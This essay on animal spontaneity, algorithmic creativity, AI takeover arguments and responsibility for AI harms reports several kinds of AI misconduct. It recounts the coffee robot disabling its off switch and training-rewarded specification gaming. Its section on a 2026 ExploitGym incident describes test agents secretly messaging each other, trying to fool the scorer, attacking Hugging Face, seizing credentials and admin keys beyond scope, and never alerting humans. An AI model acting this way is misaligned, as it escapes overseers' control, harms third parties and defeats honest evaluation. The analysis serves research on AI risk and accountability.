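Testing whether an animal varies its behaviour from within requires keeping its surroundings constant. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues did this with fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007). They glued each fly to a small hook on a meter that measured how hard it was trying to turn, and let it fly on the spot for 30 minutes inside a drum 58 millimetres across. For 13 flies the drum was blank, evenly lit and still, so nothing they did changed what they saw. Another 13 could steer a drum with a single black stripe, and 13 more could steer one with an even pattern.

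The flies kept making sharp turns even in the blank drum. If simple noise in the nervous system caused these turns, the gaps between them should have resembled the gaps between a Geiger counter's clicks, but too many were long. A random process can also produce long gaps if its rate drifts at random, but the timing of its events doesn't depend on earlier events. To test for this dependence, Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of the gaps. The shuffled sequences rarely reproduced the structure of the originals, which suggests that the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns.

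Maye and colleagues then used part of each record to predict the rest, and nonlinear models predicted it better than linear ones. They concluded that the turns come mainly from an unstable nonlinear process, in which tiny differences grow rapidly. Weather is unstable in the same way, so nobody could forecast a storm a year ahead even if the air followed deterministic laws. They accept that the process in the fly may also be deterministic. So the experiment is good evidence that animals generate varied behaviour from within, but it doesn't show that they need chance to do it.

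The evidence is also indirect, because the mechanism is inferred from the timing of turns. When Maye and colleagues simulated an agent with three linked nonlinear generators, it showed the same nonlinear signature only at settings where its turns no longer looked like a fly's. A later re-analysis, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also found that the flies' behaviour had low randomness. But the flies were tested in a blank drum, which is an unusual environment for a fly. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) found that a single feature of what a freely flying fly sees is enough to explain 93% of turning decisions. Spontaneous turns may therefore matter much less when a fly has something to look at.

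Brembs, who worked on the fly experiment, argues in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) that this variability is an evolved trait that brains control. Predictable animals are easy to exploit. The tentacled snake startles a fish on one side, and the fish's escape reflex carries it into the snake's mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because it runs from a puff of air at varying angles.

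Brains can also reduce the variability. If experimenters heat a tethered fly whenever it turns left, the fly learns to turn left less often. Even after it is removed from the leech, a leech's nervous system responds to identical electrical pulses sometimes with the signals for swimming and sometimes with those for crawling. Some variation between animals is more stable. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) found that about 70% of fruit flies in a T-shaped maze walk towards the light and 30% into the dark. They attribute the choices to a mixture of spontaneity and lasting individual differences.

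This supports the Nobles' theory better than noise in nerve cells alone would, because it shows that brains regulate how much behaviour varies. But Brembs writes that it "does not matter" whether the tiny disturbances the brain amplifies are truly random. Maye and colleagues even recommend building similar mechanisms into artificial agents. Researchers have built robots that explore using only their own deterministic rules, and *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* reports that the source of their varied behaviour looks "indecipherable" to an observer, as it does in animals.

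### Dennett's two stages

Behaviour can vary without being chosen, as in an epileptic seizure. Brembs therefore favours a two-stage model, in which the brain generates options and then selects among them for reasons. The idea goes back to William James, and Daniel Dennett worked out a version of it in 1978.

Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, imagines a student who must choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations and, based on them, accepts the Swarthmore job. Then she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago. If chance affects which considerations come to mind in time, nobody could have predicted her decision with certainty, yet either decision would make sense afterwards. Forty years later, the Nobles set out to explain the same combination of unpredictability and good sense.

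Dennett connects the model with creativity by quoting the poet Paul Valéry, who thought invention takes two, one to make up combinations and another to recognise which are valuable. Valéry gave most of the credit for genius to the second. Dennett adds that a pupil who finds a geometry proof, even one that thousands of other pupils have found, can claim to be its author in a way that someone who does long division can't.

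He then admits, with some embarrassment, that the model doesn't need chance. A computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule, but its output has no pattern that would help anyone predict the next number. Considerations that came to mind this way would serve Jones just as well. Dennett doubts that anyone could tell which kind of generator the brain used, even with a complete map of its deliberations. This complicates the Nobles' claim that their theory is testable. An experiment might show that brains generate options and test them, but it would be much harder to show that real chance supplies the options. In Nautilus, the physicist Peter Hoffmann proposes that electrical noise in the brain is the source of new ideas, but acknowledges that there is "no proof" of this.

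### A lock with 20 switches

Random search can be much faster when it keeps partial successes. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and only one combination opens it. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so setting all the switches at random each time takes about 1,048,576 tries on average. Now suppose the lock shows which switches are right after each try. If we keep those and set only the others at random, about half of the remaining switches come right each time, and the lock opens after about 5.7 tries on average.

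The coin flips are equally random in both cases, so the enormous saving comes from the feedback.

This lock is kinder than the problem that the immune system solves, because a B cell gets only an overall signal about how well its antibody binds, and nothing tells it which mutations helped. To make the lock more realistic, suppose that it shows only how many switches are right. We could flip a switch at random, keep the change if the number rises, and otherwise flip the switch back. If ten switches are wrong at the start, this takes

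20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 59

flips on average. That is still very few compared with a million. But going along the row and flipping each switch in turn takes at most 20, so here a method with no chance in it does better.

Chance is more useful when the switches interact. If two switches help only when both change together, a search that changes one at a time can get stuck, and an occasional random jump can free it. Many problems in biology and engineering are like this. But the jumps don't have to be truly random, because a pseudo-random generator of the kind Dennett describes would open the lock in the same average number of tries.

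True randomness has an advantage over numbers generated by a rule when an opponent might work out the rule. Brembs mentions that cryptographers use quantum events, such as radioactive decay, to produce random numbers for this reason. Anyone can connect a device that does this to a computer, so even if creativity did require real chance, machines could have it.

There is a more general reason to doubt that using chance is peculiar to life. De Giuli (2025), in *Noise equals endogenous control*, considers a system that random kicks, ξ(t), push into a state it would not otherwise have reached. When the noise is weak, the most likely route is the one that minimises

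S = ½ ∫ ξ(t)² dt

which is half the sum of the squared kicks over time. An engineer who wanted to steer the system to the same state with the least effort would minimise the same quantity, with ξ as the steering. One can therefore describe noise as a form of control from within. But this is as true of electronic circuits as of the chemistry of cells, and De Giuli points out that noise can "steer" a population to extinction. The mathematics doesn't distinguish living things from machines, and it doesn't turn whatever noise brings about into a purpose.

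### Programs that generate and test

Computer scientists have used the same two stages for decades. In evolutionary search, a program starts with random designs, scores each in a simulation, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that such a program had designed. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, unlike anything an engineer would have drawn.

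Reinforcement learning also depends on variation. A program that always took the action that had brought the most reward so far might never discover a better one, so programmers often make it try something else, perhaps one time in ten. Similarly, Konovalova and Pachur explain in *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously* that an animal that sometimes leaves its best feeding patch can adapt when the food supply changes, without having to work out in advance how likely a change is. Programmers often reduce the variation as the program learns, much as the heated fly makes fewer left turns.

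Language models vary their output too, because the software usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. The Nobles contrast living things with a pair of fair dice, which don't favour useful results. A trained model isn't like fair dice either, because training has made sensible continuations far more probable than nonsense. If someone asks it for a proof a hundred times, it may write a hundred different drafts, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject every draft with a gap in it. This method doesn't require anyone to list the possible proofs beforehand, so it isn't blocked by the fact that new uses for things can't be listed in advance.

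| | What varies | What tests it | Where the test came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune system | Antibody genes | How well the antibody binds | Natural selection |
| Heated fly | Turns to the left and right | Whether the fly gets hot | Natural selection made heat unpleasant, and experimenters applied it |
| Evolutionary search | Designs | A simulation | Engineers |
| Reinforcement learning | Actions | Reward | Usually engineers |
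| Language model with a proof checker | Drafts of a proof | The checker's rules | Logicians and engineers |

The last column shows the difference that matters most to the Nobles. They say that people put the randomness into a program, whereas an organism's use of chance is "actively developed by the organism itself". That isn't quite true of the immune system, because every mouse inherits its method of testing antibodies from its ancestors. The Nobles could still say that nobody gave the mouse this method to serve their own ends, but whose goals a system has doesn't affect whether it finds anything new.

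The other difference they stress is that organisms use chance at many levels, from ion channels to social life. They are right that computers don't. Engineers work hard to keep chance out of the lower levels, so that a slightly unsteady voltage still counts as a 0 or a 1. Software can have several levels of variation, since a group of AI agents can vary its words, drafts and overall approaches. This variation doesn't reach down to the molecules, but the Nobles don't explain why that would make a solution less original. The best way to find out is to look at what such machines have produced.

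### Bluffing by arithmetic

The Nobles compare life to poker, and they think an algorithm can take a player only as far as the instruction to spin a wheel of chance. But much of the skill in poker lies in deciding how to weight the wheel. Suppose that in the last round of betting the pot holds $100, and a player bets another $100 with either a winning hand or a worthless one. Her opponent has to pay $100 to call, and wins $200 if she is bluffing. If a third of her bets are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from calling is

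1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = 0

so the opponent can't profit either by always calling or by always folding. She should bluff at random, since a pattern would give her away, but the one third comes from arithmetic.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built programs that work out such frequencies for the full game. In 2017 their program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Pluribus, which they built with Facebook's AI laboratory, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without studying human games. It often opened the betting where experienced players considered this a mistake, so it had found something that generations of players had missed.

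Poker has fixed rules and clear scoring, so these victories don't show that a program could handle Jack's feelings for Jill. But the Nobles chose poker to illustrate what algorithms can't do, and algorithms turned out to play it very well.

### A famous problem, and open-ended research

The results in mathematics are much more impressive. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

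*“AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협”⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (홍, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for generations, so it is hard to see the solution as just a rearrangement of known answers.

People dispute how original the work was. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach to Navier–Stokes that he and Levent Alpöge had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI, and they released their work on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. The accusation about credit is serious, but every human mathematician builds on earlier work too.

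AI agents have done worse at open-ended research, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Agents do better on narrow tasks with a quick and definite test. One such task is to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. The title of a July 2026 post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, credits Claude Fable 5 with being the state of the art at this task and also at specification gaming, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. (People do something similar when they drink diet cola, which satisfies a taste that evolved to detect sugar.)

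One possible reason for the difference between mathematics and AI research is the amount of computation each test requires. Checking a proof takes little computation, so thousands of agents can try and fail many times. Testing a training method means training a model, so even a large budget allows far fewer tries, and each idea has to be better to begin with.

A shortage of chance is an unlikely explanation. Anyone running a language model can make its output more random by changing one number, and raising it far enough produces gibberish. So the Nobles are right that adding randomness to an algorithm doesn't make it creative. AI agents probably need better judgement about which ideas are worth trying in open-ended research, and nothing in the two case studies suggests that only a living thing could have it.

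### What a proof checker can't judge

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter about the race to solve famous problems. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goals of conceptual understanding and insight, which they said take time and human interaction. The Navier–Stokes paper is a good example of what worries them because, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, its 166 pages contain little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compares such a result to landing on the summit of Everest from the air instead of climbing it.

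Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standards for understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

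Nguyen may well be right, but in his account people still do the interpreting. A proof checker can confirm that every step is valid, but not that the proof explains anything or that the question was worth asking. Mathematicians make such judgements all the time, and sometimes they change the standards themselves, as they did when they began to accept proofs by computer. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show that AI can do this well, because people had already chosen the question. So a narrower claim about creativity remains plausible, namely that AI is still much better at meeting a standard than at finding a better one. But this claim applies to present systems, and the medallists don't suggest that molecular noise is the remedy.

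The claim that algorithms can't find new and valuable solutions is no longer tenable. The Nobles could still argue that people deserve the credit. They write that people's use of AI is "part of our spinning the wheel", which would make the Navier–Stokes proof a product of human creativity, with AI as a tool. This is reasonable when a scientist uses a computer to run a model she designed. It is less convincing when people supply only the problem and the rules for checking the answer, while the machine generates the combinations and selects the good ones. A teacher who sets a problem and marks the answer doesn't become the author of the pupil's proof. The Nobles can reply that the pupil, unlike the machine, wanted to find the proof, but that objection is about the machine's lack of its own purposes rather than its use of chance.

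## Whether AI is dangerous without biological agency

No AI agent in use today fully meets the Nobles' conditions, and perhaps no machine ever will. Many people who worry about AI think this hardly matters, because they consider a machine dangerous if it is good at pursuing a goal and the goal leaves out things people care about.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The best-known argument for this view starts from the fact that very different goals often require the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that serves another goal, as when someone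 saves money to travel.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Hossaini quotes, explains the idea with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death or instinct to survive, but it can predict that the coffee won't arrive if somebody switches it off on the way to the kitchen. A robot that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore stop people from switching it off if it can.

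Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering a cup and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the robot's goal outweighs it, and it grows with the length of the task. If the chance of a shutdown is one in a thousand every hour, a one-hour task will almost certainly finish, but a 1,000-hour task has a 63% chance of ending early.

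The argument also applies to goals that have nothing to do with coffee. Suppose a machine could bring about ten different outcomes, but only one of them if someone switches it off. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it has a reason to stay on. Developers don't pick goals at random, so they might manage to pick one that doesn't give the machine that reason.

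### Horns, elephants and brakes

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue by contrast that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two seem linked because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in their groups. But Zador and LeCun see intelligence as only a means to dominance, like horns or claws. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, which are no cleverer, often fight for dominance. They also argue that animals have an instinct to survive because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems did not evolve that way.

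Zador and LeCun had given good reasons to think that a machine needn't have a drive to survive. Russell replied in an online debate that a machine might protect itself without one. In his example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has no survival instinct and resists being switched off only because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If problems appeared, he argued, designers could change the goal or build a second machine to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee because they might fight back.

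In the example above, a safeguard in the goal would be a penalty for disabling the switch. If the robot loses 0.05 points for disabling it and gains only 0.01, it will leave the switch alone. This works as long as the designers foresee the harmful shortcut and make the penalty large enough. Russell thought they often wouldn't, and he used LeCun's employer, Facebook, as an example. Facebook had once chosen what to show people by how likely they were to click on it, and had later stopped because of the bad effects. LeCun thought this showed that people notice a bad objective and correct it, while Russell thought it showed that clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

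Both descriptions are accurate, but LeCun's remedy works only if people can still make the correction, and a machine that resists changes to its goal would prevent that. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, suggested that Zador and LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell was not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, so Russell can be cautious without thinking that disaster is likely.

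Alex Turner, who later worked on the mathematics of the question, writes in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides were confused. He thinks they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan for the goals a machine might have, or how likely training is to produce such behaviour. The distinction is useful because the coffee argument is about a robot that finds the best possible plan, while training produces machines with a mixture of habits, which may miss the best plan or never look for it. LeCun also objected in 2019 that the argument was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. That objection was fair then but no longer holds.

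Hossaini accepts Zador and LeCun's first premise, that intelligence doesn't supply a motive by itself, as do Noble and Noble, and Russell can accept it too. They disagree about what else could supply one. Zador and LeCun trace the drive to survive to natural selection, and find it reassuring that AI didn't evolve. Hossaini traces it to the way organisms maintain themselves, and worries that machines might start to evolve. Russell's example shows that an ordinary assigned goal can be enough to supply a motive.

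Soto and Sonnenschein would say that the robot's apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. That seems right about the coffee, which was the owner's idea. But the owner never wanted the robot to disable its switch, and it does so anyway. So a goal that people give a machine can still lead it to do something they would have forbidden.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has since proposed avoiding the problem by building AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without acting to change it. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Because several theories may fit the same data, the answers would be probabilities.

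Language models learn to imitate what people write, but a Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a thousand websites said that a drug was safe, the explanation could be that the drug is safe or that its manufacturer paid for the websites. Bengio and his colleagues want such a system to help with research and to check the work of AI agents. For example, before an AI agent changed a hospital's software, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the change would harm a patient, and a simple rule could block the change if the estimate was too high.

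Like the Nobles, Bengio and his colleagues locate the danger in agency, but they mean functional agency, which in their account depends on goals and the means to act as well as intelligence. Developers can choose whether to include the goals and the means to act. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias it in dangerous ways. The Nobles think giving a machine agency in their sense would take a great deal of new science, but companies are already selling systems with the kind that worries Bengio.

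One difficulty is that a prediction can change what it predicts, as in MacKay's story about the porridge. If an AI system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system rewarded in training for such successes might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them, which would be a kind of goal. Bengio and his colleagues therefore want the system's answers to depend only on the evidence, not on the effect of giving them.

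A bigger difficulty is that people tend to turn useful tools into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). First, a program that only recommends which shares to buy has to wait for a person to approve each trade, so it will lose to a program that can trade by itself. Second, a system that can choose what to look up and what to try will often learn faster than one that only receives data. Chai and Railton make a similar point about how intelligence developed in nature.

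Language models have followed this path. They began as predictors of text, which is about as close to a pure tool as AI gets. To turn one into an agent, a developer writes a short program that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Companies then train the models to work for longer, because customers want long tasks done. OpenAI calls persistence "crucial for solving complex tasks", and says that developers often want agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating.

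This objection suggests that building a Scientist AI wouldn't stop other people from building agents, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be unsafe or useless. The proposal is therefore most convincing as a way to check AI agents, since that use assumes agents will exist.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do

The events of July 2026 test these arguments much better than an imaginary robot does. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700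 went on to attack Hugging Face.

According to METR, the agents found a way within four hours to work out the hidden text for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted that text for full marks, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

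METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 mentioned gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions than on the scorer. This difference hardly matters here, because an agent would have either motive only if it was trying to pass the test.

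This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. Nobody told the agents to collect credentials, but credentials are useful for many purposes. METR found that agents often joined the attack to look for something useful, with no clear idea how it would help them. Assuming that the agents had a metabolism would not explain their behavior any better.

The assigned task doesn't explain everything, though. Many agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Some ended their runs to find out what the scorer would do, and others tried experiments that could crash the computers they were running on. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget left. It concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it thought the scorer would probably fail it anyway for having already seen the hidden text.

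A survival instinct would have led to the opposite behaviour. The agent's reasoning fits LeCun's remark that a robot has no reason to protect itself once its survival no longer helps with the task. Russell would agree, since the coffee robot values its survival only for the sake of the coffee. (Worker bees also die for their hives, so self-sacrifice isn't foreign to biology. But a bee that dies is gone, whereas ending a run leaves the model itself intact.)

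OpenAI says the agents helped one another because it had trained its models to work in teams, and the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour that caused the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

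The agents also picked up goals from one another. One paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though someone in charge had authorised the attack.

So some of the agents' goals were not assigned by a person. They came from habits learned in training and from other agents' messages. These goals belong to the agents in the weak sense that nobody else intended them. But nothing in the reports suggests that the agents had anything at stake, as a hungry animal does, and the explanation doesn't require that they did.

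The behaviour also depended heavily on the agents' instructions. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A bacterium's need for sugar doesn't depend on instructions in this way, and the finding supports LeCun's view that developers can do a lot to make a capable machine behave well. However, a critic writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that OpenAI may be mistaking relief of symptoms for a cure. If so, the tendency is still in the model and could return in situations the instructions don't cover.

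Russell's argument describes the pressure these agents were under better than it describes their characters, since they were not as single-minded as his coffee robot. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents for their consent. Another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent complied, although both were probably taking part in the hacking. A few agents refused to join the attack at all. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

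In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. OpenAI had safeguards, including monitoring that it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It left many of these safeguards off during the test because it wanted to measure what the models could do and trusted the isolated computers to contain them. This was an ordinary mistake, and it didn't require the extraordinary stupidity LeCun had in mind.

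### How the behaviour spread and varied

METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% soon joined in. Some may have joined partly because others had. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An assigned goal could explain part of this. An agent trying to pass a test has more reason to cheat once it sees others making progress that way. But the agents might also have been imitating one another, which would be unsurprising because the models first learned by imitating text. One incident can't separate these explanations, because the agents had similar training and tasks and were reading the same messages. An experiment could show some agents a teammate's cheat being rejected. If they copied it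 anyway, imitation would be the better explanation. Even that wouldn't show that they had purposes in the biologists' sense, since a tendency to copy other agents would be enough to explain the behaviour.

The behaviour also varied with the task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in ExploitGym, that none of its models had solved before the incident. One would expect this if the agents were mainly trying to complete their assigned tasks and had run out of permitted ways to do so. Agents that wanted access to other computers for its own sake would have had a reason to seek it during easy tasks too, although they would have had less time.

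METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. This alone doesn't show that the research model behaved worse, since OpenAI may have run more copies of it. If it did behave worse, the difference probably came from training, because neither model is alive and both had the same kind of task.

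Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a similar incident in a separate test. An internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, gave itself administrator access with a key that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says its models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, so an assigned goal may explain this case too.

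METR wants AI companies to investigate such incidents by asking what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This applies the idea of functional agency, since investigators can ask what an AI agent was trying to do, and change its training accordingly, without first deciding whether it has purposes of its own.

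### What intelligence adds

The claim that the danger from AI lies in agency rather than intelligence is false if "agency" means biological agency, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had none. The claim is more plausible if it means functional agency, since a system that only answers questions can't attack anyone by itself. But it still wrongly leaves out intelligence, which determines how much an agent can do.

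Suppose two AI agents each do 100,000 tasks and try to break into another computer in 1% of them, which is 1,000 attempts each. If the weaker agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the stronger one succeeds half the time, the first breaks into one computer and the second into 500, although they have the same goals and habits and differ only in ability. How often an agent tries also matters. If better training reduced the stronger agent's attempts to one task in 10,000, it would break into about five computers.

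The example probably understates the effect, because ability can also change what an agent tries. An agent that can't find a way out of its own computer, for instance, never has to decide whether to attack someone else's. In the ExploitGym runs, agents that reasoned more were more likely to find the message board and use it. They then divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

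Intelligence can also be dangerous without any machine agency, because people can supply the goals. A model that only answered questions could still help a criminal plan an attack. Zador and LeCun expected people to turn AI into weapons, and considered this a more serious worry than a robot takeover.

Biological agency could still make AI more dangerous. People can give an AI agent new instructions, retrain it or cut off its electricity. A machine that found its own energy, made its own parts and had needs that no instruction could remove would be much harder to stop. That is a good reason to take Hossaini's warning seriously, but AI agents can do serious harm without biological agency.

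## Who is responsible when an AI agent does harm

The Nobles think that as long as AI is a tool, we know who to blame when it goes wrong, as we do with a faulty database. This is less obviously true of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, since nobody told them to attack it and OpenAI didn't want them to.

Harm done by an ordinary tool can't always be traced to one person's mistake. When a bridge collapses, investigators may find that the designer made a small error, the builder used slightly weak steel and an inspector missed a crack, and that none of these mistakes alone would have caused the collapse. Finding an agent to blame doesn't clear everyone else, either. If a haulage company hires a driver it knows drinks at work, and he runs someone over, both he and the company are to blame. So we can't determine who is responsible for what an AI agent does by deciding whether it is a tool.

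### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

Causal responsibility requires only that something made a difference to what happened, so both a falling roof tile and an AI agent that deletes a customer's files can have it.

Moral responsibility, which makes blame appropriate, requires more. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, draws four conditions from earlier work on AI ethics. A responsible agent must have caused the outcome, had some control over it, and understood what was at stake, and must be able to exchange reasons with the people affected. Moruzzi is mainly interested in credit, and compares a wall of cracked clay by the artist Andy Goldsworthy with a dried-up lakebed. The cracks may look alike, but only Goldsworthy can explain why they are there. Blame works in a similar way. If a walker leaves a gate open and the cattle get out, the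 farmer can ask her why she did it, which he couldn't do if the wind had blown the gate open.

Legal responsibility is a duty that the law imposes, such as paying compensation. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, explain that the law uses such duties to deter harm and compensate victims. Neither purpose requires anyone to deserve blame. In many places, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if they locked the cage carefully.

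Moral responsibility requires an agent that can understand what it is doing, but legal liability requires only someone a court can order to pay. That can be a company, which has no body or feelings.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines had opened a *responsibility gap*. We normally blame manufacturers and operators only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. But no programmer wrote the rules that a machine learns to follow, so it may do harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented. If the machine can't deserve blame either, then nobody is responsible for that harm.

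Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. The agent learns that patients who rarely complain are easy to postpone and starts moving them to the back of the queue. The hospital had no reason to expect this, and the developer never saw the hospital's records.

One reply is that developers are still responsible for releasing the machine. Suppose a developer's tests show that its agent does something destructive in about one task in 100,000, and customers give it ten million tasks a month. The developer can't predict which tasks will go wrong, but it can predict about 100 destructive incidents a month, and it fully controls whether to release the agent. This reply narrows Matthias's gap but doesn't close it, because it doesn't cover harms of a kind nobody had reason to expect. The gap should also shrink as incidents accumulate, since after July 2026, for example, no AI company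 can plausibly say it never imagined that its agents might break out of a test.

Another reply is that the law can make somebody pay without blaming anyone, as it does with the tiger. This is arguably fair even to a company that took every reasonable precaution, because the company profits from its agents and can insure itself against accidents, while the victim may have had no say in the matter. It is a good way to compensate victims, but it doesn't settle whom the postponed patients should be angry with, and in some cases there may be nobody to blame.

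### Whether an AI agent could deserve blame

If a machine could be morally responsible, it might fill the gap in responsibility itself. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) think that current AI systems aren't genuine agents, but they don't rule out a future system that is a limited moral agent without being conscious.

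Formosa and his colleagues use toasters to explain what would make a machine a moral agent. One toaster gets hot enough to burn people, and another has a warning light that its designers added for safety. Neither decides anything. An imaginary third toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people, but it can still do too little to count as a moral agent. A system that could recognise moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations, weigh them against one another and act on the result might count as a limited moral agent. They suggest that engineers could try to build such a system by combining ethical principles with learning from examples.

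The argument is strongest if moral deliberation means taking the right considerations into account and acting on them, since it isn't obvious that this requires experience. The agent that vetoed a manipulative email during the Hugging Face incident already produced something that looked like such deliberation. But Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that apparent deliberation may be only sophisticated pattern matching.

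On what has been called the standard view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know right from wrong, and both abilities require consciousness. The dispute is about whether consciousness is necessary for moral agency. It isn't sufficient, since a bear that steals food from campers is conscious but doesn't deserve moral blame.

Other objections to holding AI agents responsible concern what happens after the harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can't punish a machine that can't suffer. We also expect wrongdoers to understand why people blame them and to make amends. An AI agent can restore deleted files and apologize, but the apology doesn't show that it understands the blame, because it could write an equally moving one for something it never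 did. Developers can retrain the agent, but that no more holds it responsible than repairing a car's brakes holds the car responsible.

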